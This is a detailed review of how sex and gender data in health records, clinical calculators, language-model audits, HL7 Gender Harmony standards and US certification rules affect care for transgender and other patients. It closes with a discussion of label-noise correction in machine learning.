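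Deb and colleagues' main finding is that 16 of the 84 tools mislabel the field. Fifteen ask for "gender" and offer male or female, and one asks for "sex" and offers man or woman. This mostly tests wording, so a tool that asks for "sex" and offers male or female passes, even though a doctor treating a transgender man still can't tell whether the formula depends on his hormone levels, his anatomy or his legal marker. Deb and colleagues do not report how many tools include a definition of the term, a reason for using it, or advice for doctors whose patients fit neither option.

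Reviewers traced the formulas back to the original studies. Of the 70 studies that clearly mentioned sex or gender, 55 took it from health records and 13 asked the participants. Most of these formulas were therefore fitted to recorded sex, which may have meant different things in different hospitals. For most patients, the record, anatomy and hormones agree, so the formula works without anyone having to decide which of them it depends on. When they disagree, the original study may give a doctor no basis for choosing which sex to enter.

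The review did not test whether a different entry would change a tool's result. Doing that takes a formula and a patient.

### One patient, two kidney results

Doctors usually estimate kidney function with a formula based on creatinine, a waste product that muscles release and kidneys remove. A high level can mean that the kidneys are working slowly or that the patient has a lot of muscle. Men have more muscle on average, so the formula uses sex as a stand-in for muscle mass.

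*Approach to Interpreting Common Laboratory Pathology Tests in Transgender Individuals* presents the case of a 68-year-old transgender woman who has taken oestrogen for more than 20 years. She needs a coronary angiogram, a heart scan that uses a dye which can harm weak kidneys. Her creatinine is 1.23 milligrams per decilitre. *Association between Kidney Function and Framingham Global Cardiovascular Disease Risk Score* sets out the widely used 2009 formula, which gives these results for the two entries:

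$$\text{F: } 144 \times (1.23/0.7)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{68} = 45$$

$$\text{M: } 141 \times (1.23/0.9)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{68} = 60$$

The results are in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size, and a result below 60 counts as stage 3 chronic kidney disease. With an F, she would be in stage 3 and would get fluids through a drip before the scan, whereas an M would put her in stage 2 without the fluids. The M result reaches 60 only because it is rounded up from 59.9.

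Her cardiologist had neither number. The laboratory could not report an estimate without an M or F on the request form, and had not reported one for 18 months. The laboratory was in a sense abstaining, but this did not prompt anyone to supply the missing information.

Switching the entry from F to M raises the result by about 33% for any patient whose creatinine is above 0.9. The transgender man in *Transgender Person and Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV* had an estimate of 52 as female and 69 as male. He needed the estimate for a drug that prevents HIV, and doctors generally avoid starting the standard tablet when the estimate is below 60. Two other kidney formulas also put him below 60 with one entry and above it with the other. A 2021 revision of the main formula removed race but kept sex, and it gives the woman with the heart scan 48 or 64, depending on the sex entered.

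Hormones change muscle, so it is not obvious whether F or M is the right entry for sex. *Effects of gender affirming hormone therapy with testosterone on renal function* pooled three studies of people assigned female at birth who had started testosterone. After a year, their estimated kidney function had fallen by 17 with F in the formula and by 0.6 with M. The researchers think the early fall probably reflects a change in creatinine production, not kidney damage. If so, software that kept using F could warn of kidney disease in a healthy man. But both figures come from the formula, so they do not show that the M result is accurate.

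A doctor who needs an accurate figure can measure kidney function directly. Collister, Saad and colleagues (2021), in *Response to “Assessment of Renal Function in Transgender Patients With Kidney Disease”*, agree that this is sometimes necessary, but note that it isn't feasible at every visit and that 24-hour urine collections are often inaccurate even in specialist hospitals. It would be cheaper to run the formula first, once as male and once as female, and order the measurement only if a treatment threshold falls between the two results.

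That check is harder when a company keeps its formula secret. Albert and Delano (2021), in *This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender*, describe a bathroom scale that estimates body fat by passing a small current through the user. Its app asked Kendra Albert, who is nonbinary, to choose between pictures of a person in a skirt and a person in trousers. Switching from the skirt to the trousers lowered Albert's body fat reading by ten percentage points. A published formula of the same kind adds 4.2 kilograms of fat-free mass for a man, which would lower the reading by six percentage points for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. Without the scale's formula, Albert could not tell which reading was more accurate.

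### Inferring gender from codes

Researchers have to identify transgender patients to find out how often such errors affect them, but the field for gender identity is often empty. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1.5 million patients at a Boston hospital group. All of them had a legal sex on file, but only 20% had an entry for gender identity or sex assigned at birth. In Ontario, 0.8% of nearly 400,000 primary care patients had an entry for gender identity.

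Some researchers fill the gap with a computational phenotype, a rule or model that infers a characteristic from other data in the record. Gronsbell and colleagues reviewed 20 phenotypes for gender; 19 were written rules and one used a language model. Many of the rules search doctors' notes for words such as "transgender", and some check for operations such as a hysterectomy, in addition to the diagnosis codes (such as gender dysphoria) and hormone prescriptions that claims researchers use. The diagnosis codes can themselves be misleading. In 2017 an existing US code for gender identity disorder in adults was renamed "dual role transvestism", and many transgender adults still have that code on file.

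These rules work best for people who have sought treatment and whose doctors have documented it. They tend to miss people who do not want treatment, cannot get it or have not told their doctor. Some patients ask their doctor to leave the diagnosis off because they are on a parent's insurance. A rule for a US cancer database would have identified only 0.003% of patients as transgender. Another rule, for HIV clinics in New York, was less accurate for Hispanic patients.

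A conflict between a patient's recorded sex and gender can be a poor sign that the patient is transgender. At the Boston hospital group, researchers read the charts of patients whom a rule had picked out only because these two fields disagreed, and none of the patients was transgender. The conflicts were apparently label noise, so a system that treated them as evidence that a patient was transgender would have been wrong each time.

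Most of the 20 studies tested their algorithm by having people read patients' charts. This is circular, because the algorithm and the reader depend on the same record. Suppose a clinic has 100 transgender patients, and only 40 of them have charts with any sign of it. The algorithm finds 38 of those 40, and the readers find all 40. The algorithm appears to have found 95% of transgender patients, when it has found 38%. The other 60 count as correct negatives. Eleven of the studies checked only the patients the algorithm had picked out, so they could not detect anyone it missed.

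Two studies compared methods of identifying transgender patients from their records with patients' self-reports. At Fenway Health, a Boston centre specialising in care for sexual and gender minorities, an algorithm found 87% of transgender patients. Among 1.5 million US veterans, a rule based on diagnosis codes found 34%, and fewer than half of those it picked out had reported a transgender identity. Fenway's patients may be more open with their doctors, and some veterans may not want to give this information to a government agency. Self-report is a better standard than the chart, but it also depends on whether people feel safe answering.

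Insurance data have the same problem. *Utilization and Costs of Gender-Affirming Care in a Commercially Insured Transgender Population* identified 0.04% of members as transgender in 2019, while survey estimates range from 0.1% to 2%. The study counted people who had transgender-related diagnosis codes on two dates at least 30 days apart. Some of the gap is error, because the codes miss people whose doctors billed for their treatment under another diagnosis.

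But much of the gap could arise because the two methods count different things. Diagnosis codes record care received under a diagnosis, while survey answers record how people identify, so a transgender woman who wants no treatment belongs in the survey count but not in the diagnosis count. The study also required two codes, to avoid counting stray errors, which excluded anyone with only one relevant visit. It covered only people with commercial insurance, and transgender people are more likely than others to be unemployed or uninsured. The survey estimates themselves differ twentyfold, presumably in part because their questions differ.

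The trend supports this reading. The count rose from 178 per million in 2010 to 411 in 2019, as more insurers began to pay for treatment and doctors had more reason to use the codes. The number of transgender people may not have risen as fast. Of those counted in 2019, 65% were receiving hormones, so 411 per million is a reasonable count of people in treatment but a poor count of transgender people.

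The study was more careful with the sex field. Its researchers could not tell whether the field recorded a member's gender identity or sex assigned at birth, so they used prescriptions instead to classify hormone treatment.

### Changing the sex given to a language model

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test as the Bordeaux triage study on five language models and ten doctors. Each had to decide whether a patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The researchers swapped the patient's gender in some versions of a case and removed it in others. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. The researchers treated the majority answer of three doctors on the original case as correct.

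| | Accuracy on original cases | Average fall after the gender edits |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 90.5% | 2.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 10.4 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 2.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 15.0 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | 3.3 points |

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that language models are more sensitive than doctors to changes in gender. Measured by the fall in accuracy, this is clearly true of Qwen and DeepSeek, but Llama's accuracy fell no more than the doctors' did. The doctors also had an advantage on the original cases, because accuracy was judged against their own answers.

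It is unclear how much of the fall is due to gender, because GPT-4o rewrote the cases and the experiment had no control that reworded them without changing gender or tone. Other edits made the patient sound more emphatic or less certain, and DeepSeek lost more than 12 points under every kind of edit. Adding a few words such as "maybe" cut GPT-4o's accuracy on whether a patient needed a visit from 96.0% to 86.6%, even on cases where the doctors' majority answer had not changed. The model may therefore be sensitive to rewording in general. Most of the differences in accuracy between originally female and originally male patients were also too small to be statistically significant.

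Removing gender lowered accuracy about as much as swapping it. Qwen's accuracy in judging whether a patient needed a visit fell from 92.7% to 79.1% after a swap and to 76.8% after removal. A hospital that hides the sex field from such a model should therefore test the new version rather than assume it is neutral.

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis, left it out, and required four models to answer "male" or "female". At a middle setting for randomness, ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) chose female 70% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four models labelled every cardiology patient male and every psychiatry patient female. Depression and anxiety are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men, so labelling every psychiatry patient female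 greatly exaggerates the real difference.

The researchers then added a third answer, "abstain". ChatGPT chose it every time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 84% of the time, Gemini 80% and DeepSeek 58%. Offering only two answers had evidently caused many of the guesses, as the compulsory choice of M or F did at LifeLabs. Designers who want a model to abstain when a patient's sex is unclear have to include that option.

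In a third test, Tsintsiper and colleagues stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. Depending on the model, the lists for the male and female versions differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases. This probably overstates the effect of sex, because the models' output is partly random and the paper does not describe comparing repeated answers for patients of the same sex. When the researchers increased the randomness for the same patients, the overlap between ChatGPT's male and female lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 means identical diagnoses, so chance accounts for some of the difference.

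Changes in a model's answers are more worrying when they consistently go in one direction than when there are simply many of them. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that Qwen, one of three Chinese models tested, suggested that women needed less pain medication. Replacing M and F with a more detailed label can also introduce bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases with 32 different descriptions of the patient. The models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times more often for some patients labelled LGBTQIA+ than for other groups, although the clinical details were the same. Accurately recording that a man is transgender might therefore lead to both the right screening and an unnecessary psychiatric referral.

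These experiments provide little evidence about patients whose recorded sex conflicts with their anatomy. Before editing gender, Gourabathina and colleagues removed every case that contained a word from a long list, which included "cervix", "pregnant" and "testosterone", and even "ultrasound" and "thyroid". Tsintsiper and colleagues wrote their cases so that sex would not matter. Avoiding cases where sex matters is a sensible way to look for stereotypes, because a changed answer is then hard to justify, but it excludes patients such as a man recorded as male who needs cervical screening. Guerra-Adames and colleagues came closer to testing such cases in their triage study when they flipped the sex field and left the gendered words in the notes, although the contradiction was artificial.

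### The case for keeping the field

Removing sex from the kidney formula would make it less accurate for most people. Since the M result is about 33% higher than the F result, a single formula halfway between them would overstate women's kidney function by about 15% and understate men's by about 13%. Doctors might then give some women too high a dose of a drug that the kidneys remove, and deny some men a drug they could safely take. Researchers could fit a new formula without sex, but creatinine and age alone are poor indicators of how much muscle a patient has. The case of the transgender woman with no M or F on her form also shows that an empty field can leave a doctor worse off than an imperfect estimate would.

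A third option on the form would not solve this by itself. A formula needs a number for each answer, and researchers can estimate one for X only if the original study included enough patients with an X. Even then the estimate might be poor, because these patients can differ greatly in hormone levels and muscle mass. Deb and colleagues warn that extra categories without adequate data could add uncertainty without improving predictions.

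A data field can improve a model's average accuracy even when the model fails for one group. Albert and Delano (2022) discuss a model that used health records to find patients who might benefit from drugs to prevent HIV. Male sex was one of its six most useful predictors, which is plausible because most new infections in the US are in men. But the model identified none of the cases among patients recorded as female. A transgender woman who changed her sex marker to F would probably have received a lower risk score, although her actual risk had not changed. None of the papers that Albert and Delano found on machine learning with health records explained how the sex data was collected, so a reader could not have anticipated this problem.

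Designers can also reconsider whether a formula needs to include sex. A common score for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat used to give women an extra point. The European Society of Cardiology removed that point in 2024 because, as Deb and colleagues explain, being female mainly changes the effect of other risk factors and does not raise the risk independently. Since that decision was based on evidence about stroke, it would be a poor reason to drop sex from the kidney formula.

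A model may still infer a patient's sex from text or images after the sex field is deleted. In *Beyond Human Perception*, researchers trained a model to identify sex from hand X-rays and tested it on 44 patients who were transgender or had conditions that affect sex development. It gave the sex the researchers counted as correct for 34 patients. For the 11 transgender patients, that was sex assigned at birth, and the model matched it in nine.

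### Systems that outsiders have not tested

On MDCalc, a doctor sees the two options for sex and can consider which to choose. A calculator built into a hospital's record software can fill in the patient's sex automatically, so the doctor may not notice that anyone made a choice. Deb and colleagues did not examine these built-in calculators. Outsiders often can't tell which sex field the software uses unless the vendor discloses it.

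The language model experiments tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on written cases, and newer models may behave differently. They also tested the models alone, and Gourabathina and colleagues note that they did not study doctors working with a model, who might catch or adopt its mistakes. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that language models handled missing data in emergency triage better than conventional machine learning did, but this does not show how a particular hospital's system handles a missing sex field. None of these audits covers insurers' own models, including any that learn from past claim decisions.

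A hospital could take a month of results from each calculator that uses sex, rerun them with the other sex entered, and count how many cross a treatment threshold. This would show which calculators depend most on the field. To find out which result was right, staff would have to examine some of the patients, starting with those whose hormones or anatomy don't match their recorded sex.

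## How health records were changed to hold more than one sex or gender field

A hospital can find patients whose hormones or anatomy differ from their recorded sex only if its records store those facts separately. Many records had a single field for all of them, and the codes for that field varied. Lau, Antonio and colleagues (2020), in *An Environmental Scan of Sex and Gender in Electronic Health Records*, compared published definitions from Canadian health systems and found 21 different value sets for sex and 22 for gender. The letter U could mean unknown, undetermined or undifferentiated, and some lists used "undifferentiated" only for stillbirths. If two provinces pooled their data, the same code could cover both a baby whose sex was unclear at birth and an adult whom nobody had asked.

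Lau and colleagues also cite reports of software rejecting tests for transgender patients who had changed their recorded birth sex to match their gender. The main attempt to fix such problems was the Gender Harmony Project, which the standards body HL7 began in 2019. In August 2021, the project published a model that replaces the single field with five elements.

### The five elements

*Gender harmony* (2022), the paper that sets out the model, attributes the old design to an assumption that one piece of data, often with two possible values, was enough. The new model allows a patient to have several entries for each element, and any entry can change over time.

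Gender identity is the patient's own description, which only the patient can supply. McClure and Macumber say that it should guide how staff treat the patient in conversation, and that software should not use it for clinical assessments or payment. The minimum list of values is female, male, nonbinary and unknown. A region can add values if each one maps to a value on that list. In its comments on a draft federal standard, the HL7 Gender Harmony Project gave the example of Hawaii adding māhū, a Native Hawaiian identity. A system without this value would keep the word as text under "another gender identity".

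The patient also provides the name to use and the pronouns. If a form requires a legal name, the sender should include the name to use alongside it.

The fourth element, recorded sex or gender, stores a value copied from a document, along with its source. The project's sample entry is an M from an original birth certificate issued in Los Angeles County. The certificate was valid from January 1987 to October 1999, and the entry dates from October 2022. The element can also store the name and definition of the field on the original document. The same patient could have a second entry with an F from a passport. In a single-field database, one letter would have overwritten the other, or a clerk would have treated the difference as a mistake. Here the record keeps both as accurate copies, each labeled with its source document.

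The project's proposed lists also have separate codes for some of the reasons for a missing value that a database null doesn't distinguish. There is one code for patients who decline to answer, another for patients whose answer is unknown, and a third for patients whose answer is not on the list. A clerk can then follow up on the unknown answers without asking patients who have already declined.

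### One patient with several sex values

The fifth element, the sex parameter for clinical use, is the one meant for medical decisions. It indicates which sex-based range or procedure applies in a particular clinical context. A clinician or a rules system sets it, and it can link to supporting observations, such as a hormone level or a list of the patient's organs. Its value can be female, male, unknown or "specified", which means the patient has documented characteristics that do not fully match either sex in that context.

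In the new model, the transgender man in McClure and Macumber's example would have this record:

| Element | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | M | His own statement |
| Sex parameter for imaging | F | Anatomy |
| Sex parameter for laboratory tests | M "or more complicated" | Hormone treatment |
| Sex parameter for operating room devices | F | Anatomy |

The laboratory entry is complicated because one blood sample can go through many tests. Testosterone raises haemoglobin, so the male range may be right for that result once he has taken it for long enough. Both versions of the kidney formula may be unsuitable for his creatinine result. An entry of "specified" would signal that the laboratory should not apply either version automatically, but it would not supply a better formula, so someone would still have to decide what to do with the result.

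The HL7 Gender Harmony Project first called this element "sex for clinical use", and the later name makes it clearer that the value is a setting for a particular task. However, the model also allows a hospital to store one value for the whole patient. If every program then read that value, the hospital would have recreated the old field under a new name. The project asked the US government for separate entries for clinical tests, imaging, laboratory work and procedures. It also asked for one for the marker on the patient's health insurance, so that a billing program would have no reason to use a clinical value.

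HL7's implementation guide discourages the use of a sex category in most software. It recommends that automated advice to clinicians rely instead on specific facts about the patient. For example, a reminder for cervical screening would check whether the patient has a cervix. Where an existing rule depends on sex, the guide recommends that its designers explain how to choose the value, which the sex parameter then holds.

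A list of each patient's organs is the better basis for screening reminders when the record is complete, but someone has to fill in the list and update it after surgery. If a clinic had just introduced the list, a system that invited only people with a documented cervix would miss most women. The system would need to use recorded sex when the list was empty, which would still leave out a transgender man with a cervix who was recorded as M until someone asked him about his organs.

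According to the guide, temporarily changing a patient's sex entry to get a service approved can also set off hundreds of new results or warnings each time, because the software reassesses the patient's old tests as if they belonged to someone of the other sex. Clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings may start to ignore the useful ones.

### Sex assigned at birth

The HL7 Gender Harmony Project warned against the simpler solution of recording everyone's sex at birth and using it for all medical purposes. It called the field "open to clinically dangerous misuse", partly because the field's meaning varies from place to place. The project suggested "Gender Marker on Original Birth Certificate" as a more accurate label, since a clerk can check that marker and later amendments do not change it.

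McClure and Macumber's second reason is that an observation made at birth doesn't describe an adult's body, which would be true even if everyone agreed on a definition. A transgender man's birth entry stays the same after a hysterectomy or ten years of testosterone, although the screening he needs and the reference ranges that fit his blood tests may have changed.

Despite this warning, the birth entry is still useful. Many transgender men have had no surgery on their reproductive organs, so an F recorded at birth is a better guide to whether a patient has a cervix than an M on an insurance card. A clinic can use the entry to decide which patients to ask, but it is dangerous for software to treat it as confirmation.

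Researchers also use sex assigned at birth to count transgender people. In 2022 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended that surveys ask separate questions about sex assigned at birth and current gender. Comparing the answers identifies transgender people, including those who describe themselves only as men or women. Researchers cannot make this comparison if a record discards sex assigned at birth.

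People who had worked on the two projects tried to reconcile them in *Will Clinical Standards Not Be Part of the Choir* (2022). They found that the projects agreed on the core concepts, and they proposed value sets for gender identity, recorded sex or gender, and sex for clinical use, along with ways to cross-tabulate these fields in population studies. Birth sex can then stay in the record as one kind of recorded sex, with its source attached. A researcher can compare it with gender identity to count transgender patients, while a laboratory can use the sex for clinical use field instead. They acknowledged that some definitions still needed clarifying before researchers could assess how gender identity and assigned gender align.

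### US requirements from 2023 to 2026

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but according to ONC, over 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software. A change in the certification requirements therefore affects most American patients' records.

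In December 2023 the agency issued a rule known as HTI-1. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Overview Fact Sheet* (2023), the rule set a new baseline version of the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), the federal list of data that certified systems must be able to exchange. It also changed what the software must let staff record. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *§170.315(a)(5) Patient demographics and observations*, lists sex, sex parameter for clinical use, sexual orientation, gender identity, name to use and pronouns. Four of the five Gender Harmony elements are on that list. The fifth, recorded sex or gender, is not listed under that name; the list has only "sex", the ambiguous label that had prompted the reform.

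On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168. It required federal agencies to recognise two sexes, male and female, which it described as unchangeable, and to stop asking for gender identity on their forms. KFF Health News' *Doctors Will No Longer Be Required To Record Patients’ Sexual Orientation* summarises what followed. In February 2025, Medicare dropped questions about sexual orientation and gender identity from its enrolment forms. The U.S. DOGE Service, a White House cost-cutting unit, said it had removed gender identity from the personal information pages of patients in the veterans' health system. By April, the change had reached private software companies.

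The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) made this change through enforcement discretion, in which an agency leaves a rule in place and announces that it will not enforce part of it. To keep a health record product certified, developers now have to show only that it can record sex with two codes, female and male. ONC no longer requires them to demonstrate fields for sexual orientation or gender identity. It also stopped requiring the sex parameter for clinical use, the name to use and pronouns under the certification criteria that refer to the federal core data set.

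Companies can still keep the fields in their products, and hospitals can still fill them in. But a hospital that records a sex parameter can no longer assume that a certified system receiving the record has a field for it.

The government then began to rewrite the standards. AHIMA's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a fact sheet from an association of health records professionals, describes HTI-5, a proposed rule published in December 2025. The rule would adopt version 3.1 of the core data set, in which the government had removed or updated the entries for sex, sexual orientation and gender identity to comply with the executive order. The agency also withdrew an earlier proposal to move to version 4. The sex parameter, name to use and pronouns are in version 5, so a federal baseline of 3.1 would leave them out.

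The final HTI-5 rule appeared on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some provisions that start on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. But the final version removes 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026).

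The rule's effect on the demographic fields is less clear than these totals suggest. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed patient demographics among seven criteria to revise. The final rule also revises seven, so demographics is probably still one of them, though the matching totals don't prove it. The table of contents in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, has no separate heading for the demographics criterion, so any change to it presumably falls under the part on standards. Any change may make little immediate difference to software companies, because the agency had already stopped enforcing the newer fields in 2025. It would matter more to a later administration, which could end enforcement discretion with a notice but would have to make a new rule to restore a requirement that HTI-5 had deleted.

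### What HTI-5 did to disclosure about AI models

The final rule's effect on AI is much clearer. HTI-1 had required certified software to show clinicians a set of facts, often compared to a nutrition label, about any predictive model it supplied. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the training data, the results of testing on demographic groups and the source of funding among these facts. They also included whether a model used sex or gender identity as an input.

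HTI-5 removes the requirements to display these facts and keep them up to date. Developers also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive models to get certified. Federal officials justify the whole rule by its savings, which they estimate at $1.55 billion in present value, and argue that developers will have more time for what health care providers need. Pennic gives no separate savings figure for the AI provisions.

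The loss has a real but limited effect on the problem of recorded sex. With a label that listed "sex" as an input, a hospital could have identified which of its models used the field and rerun them with the other value entered. The label would not have shown whether a model had learned from birth sex, a billing marker or the patient's own answer. A large hospital can still demand a list of inputs in its contract with the vendor, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and may have to accept the software without one.

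### The case for a single, biological sex field

The US government and the Gender Harmony Project disagree about what a health record should include about sex, and the government's reasons go beyond cost. Executive Order 14168 treats sex as a biological fact and gender identity as a subjective feeling that cannot replace sex as a basis for identifying people. On this view, a database that lets gender identity overwrite sex loses a fact that services need, including services reserved for women. Two fixed values are also easy to compare across hospitals and over time, unlike the 21 Canadian value sets.

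The British government commissioned the Sullivan Review (2025) from Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London. She found that public bodies had often replaced questions about sex with questions about gender, or had merged the two, so it was unclear what the answers meant. She recommended that public bodies collect data on biological sex by default and, if they also need data on gender identity, ask about it in a separate question.

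A small number of reclassified people can greatly change the recorded rate of a disease that is rare in one sex. Suppose a health service has 50,000 patients recorded as female, and a disease affects 1 in 5,000 women and 1 in 100 men. If all 50,000 were born female, the service would expect ten cases. If 250 of them were born male and have the male rate of the disease, it would expect between 12 and 13, about a quarter more. For a disease that affects 10% of women and 12% of men, the same 250 people would raise the female rate only from 10% to 10.01%. People who disagree about whether mixing distorts the data could therefore each find a statistic to support their view.

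The review also criticised the National Health Service for letting patients change the gender marker on their record and giving them a new patient number when they did. The old sex entry could disappear from view, and a transgender man registered as male would not get automatic invitations to cervical screening. The review recommended ending the practice because of the risks to care, screening and the protection of children. The Gender Harmony Project describes the same failure, but it would let the man's marker change and record that he has a cervix, whereas the review would keep him marked as female.

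Both sides therefore object to using one field for both sex and gender identity. Under the executive order, sex is not a synonym for gender identity, and the Gender Harmony model puts them in separate elements. Neither side wants a clerk to guess a patient's anatomy from a letter that may describe identity. They disagree about whether medical software should use sex at birth and whether records should routinely include gender identity.

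The better remedy depends on the task. To study differences between the sexes across a population, researchers need a value that means the same thing for everyone, so they can't use a sex parameter that changes from one test to the next. The birth value doesn't change after surgery or years of hormones, which makes it less useful for an individual patient's care. It is also a problem for intersex patients, because doctors may learn little about their hormones or organs from the letter on a birth certificate.

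It is odd that the federal change removed the sex parameter, because of all the new fields, it is the most concerned with biology and depends on observations of the body rather than on the patient's identity. It would only be used to choose a reference range, although the government could argue that a record giving one person a male value for a blood test and a female value for a scan contradicts the executive order's definition of sex. A cautious drafter could have kept the parameter under another name and still required every patient to have a single, fixed entry for sex.

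### Privacy and reluctance to disclose

Separate sex and gender fields can reveal that a patient is transgender. If a transgender man's record contains only an M, a receptionist can't tell, but once it also contains the F from his birth certificate, anyone who can see both fields can work it out. The Sullivan Review's remedy would also expose him, because a permanent F would appear beside a man's name.

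Leaving out a dedicated gender identity field does not always protect privacy, however. HL7's guide says that some clinicians put being transgender on a patient's list of medical problems because they find nowhere else to record it, and that some have left it there after the patient asked them to remove it. The guide adds that many employers require access to health records. A gender identity field that only the care team can see may be more private than a diagnosis included in every referral.

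The Gender Harmony model can also reduce what each recipient learns. A laboratory needs to know which range to apply to a blood test, so the hospital can send the sex parameter without the patient's gender identity or birth certificate. A receptionist needs the name and pronouns but not the imaging value. A request that combines a man's name with a female setting for a pelvic scan can still reveal that the patient is transgender. *Will Clinical Standards Not Be Part of the Choir* includes privacy and the "least intrusive alternatives" among its principles, which would favour asking about an organ only when a decision depends on it.

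Clinicians may overestimate how many patients object to such questions. In a US study of emergency departments that Haider and colleagues published in 2017, nearly 80% of clinicians thought patients would refuse to give their sexual orientation, but only about 10% of patients said they would. Sexual orientation is a different question from gender identity, and it is easier to say in a survey that you would answer than to answer at a busy front desk. The figure may also be out of date. Patients who were willing to answer in 2017 may be less willing now that the federal government has ordered its agencies to stop recognising gender identity, and the people the new fields were meant to describe have the most to fear.

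### Whether staff fill in the fields and software uses them

Lau and colleagues noted in 2020 that American certification rules required record software to include sex and gender fields but did not require health care providers to collect the data. As one would expect, most patients at the Boston hospital group that Gronsbell and colleagues cite had no entry for gender identity.

Requiring providers to report the data still left large gaps, at least at first. Federally funded health centres, which serve many low-income patients, had to start reporting gender identity in 2016. Grasso and colleagues (2019) found that it was missing for about 63% of patients in the first year. That was a smaller share than in the Boston group, though the two figures cover different clinics and years. A model trained on such data would learn mostly from patients whom staff had asked and who had felt able to answer.

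Many hospital systems exchange messages in an older HL7 format that has a fixed slot for "administrative sex". McClure and Macumber planned to leave this slot unchanged and put the five new elements elsewhere in the message, and they stated that the old slot is not one of them. This spares hospitals from rebuilding thousands of connections at once. But a laboratory system that reads only the old slot will keep choosing reference ranges by administrative sex, even if a doctor has filled in the sex parameter.

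The National Committee for Quality Assurance, a US non-profit, publishes measures of how well health plans deliver care, and plans covering about 191 million people report them. According to HL7's guide, measures that required a patient to be male or female left out nonbinary patients. The committee later widened its cervical screening measure to include patients whose record had a female administrative gender, a female sex assigned at birth or a female sex parameter for clinical use, and patients without a cervix could be excluded. A transgender man with an M on his insurance could therefore be counted as overdue if someone had filled in one of the other fields.

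Billing has been slower to change. The override codes that insurers accept do not use the sex parameter, and the clinical calculators that Deb and colleagues reviewed had no way to enter "specified". For patients in these systems, the reform may have improved their records without changing how the software works.

Supporters have mostly argued for the model by explaining how the errors arise. HL7's members voted on it in a formal consensus process, so its authority rests on expert agreement, which does not show that patients fare better. One of the six actions Lau and colleagues proposed for Canada was to "demonstrate the benefits in tangible terms." A convincing study would compare missed screenings, wrongly flagged blood tests or denied claims at the same hospitals before and after they adopted the new fields.

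Comparing patients' care before and after the new fields were added is difficult because the fields also change which patients researchers can identify. Suppose a hospital can identify 40 transgender patients before the change, most of them in specialist care, and 100 afterwards. If 30 of the first group and 60 of the second are up to date with screening, the rate appears to fall from 75% to 60%, even if nobody's care got worse. Researchers could follow the original 40 patients through the change, or count claims in which the procedure conflicts with the recorded sex, which they can identify the same way in both periods. They could also compare hospitals that kept the new fields after 2025 with those that dropped them, allowing for the likelihood that the two groups already treated transgender patients differently.

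## How an objective can allow for categories that do not fit

Better fields help only if the software that uses them has a suitable objective, which is the score its designers try to improve when they write a rule or train a model. If a system scores higher by agreeing with a faulty field or with past denials, it can score well while refusing valid claims. Researchers have proposed several ways to allow for bad categories, but they designed many of them for label noise, and those can fail when the field itself is faulty.

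### Correcting for label noise

The usual model of label noise is a table of probabilities called the transition matrix, T. Its entry T(i,j) is the probability that a case whose true class is i gets the label j. Suppose clerks enter M for 10% of the patients who should have an F, and F for 2% of those who should have an M. Then T(F,M) is 0.1, T(M,F) is 0.02, and the chances of a correct entry are 0.9 for F and 0.98 for M.

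Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, showed how to use T in training. In their "forward" correction, the model predicts the true class, and the training program uses T to turn this into a prediction of the label. If the model gives a patient a 90% chance of being F, the chance that the record has an F is:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.812$$

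The program scores the model on 0.812 instead of 0.9 to allow for the clerks' errors. A "backward" correction instead applies the inverse of T to the model's penalties. Patrini and colleagues proved that if T is known and has an inverse, both corrections have the same best solution as training on clean labels.

In practice, the corrections often do worse than cruder methods, and researchers have usually blamed poor estimates of T. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* by giving forward correction the exact T. On standard image collections, accuracy rose above that of uncorrected training, then fell back to the same level. The proof assumes unlimited data, but a large network trained on limited data eventually memorises every label, including the wrong ones. Adding a pretrained network and Mixup, which blends pairs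 of training images, raised accuracy from 86.8% to 95.6% at a noise rate of 20%. Mixup alone also reached 95.6%, so the correction may have added little at that rate.

Accuracy also improved steadily as Feng and colleagues increased the number of labels per image from one to ten. A hospital might hold ten copies of a patient's sex marker, but if nine systems copied it from the first, the ten copies are equivalent to one label.

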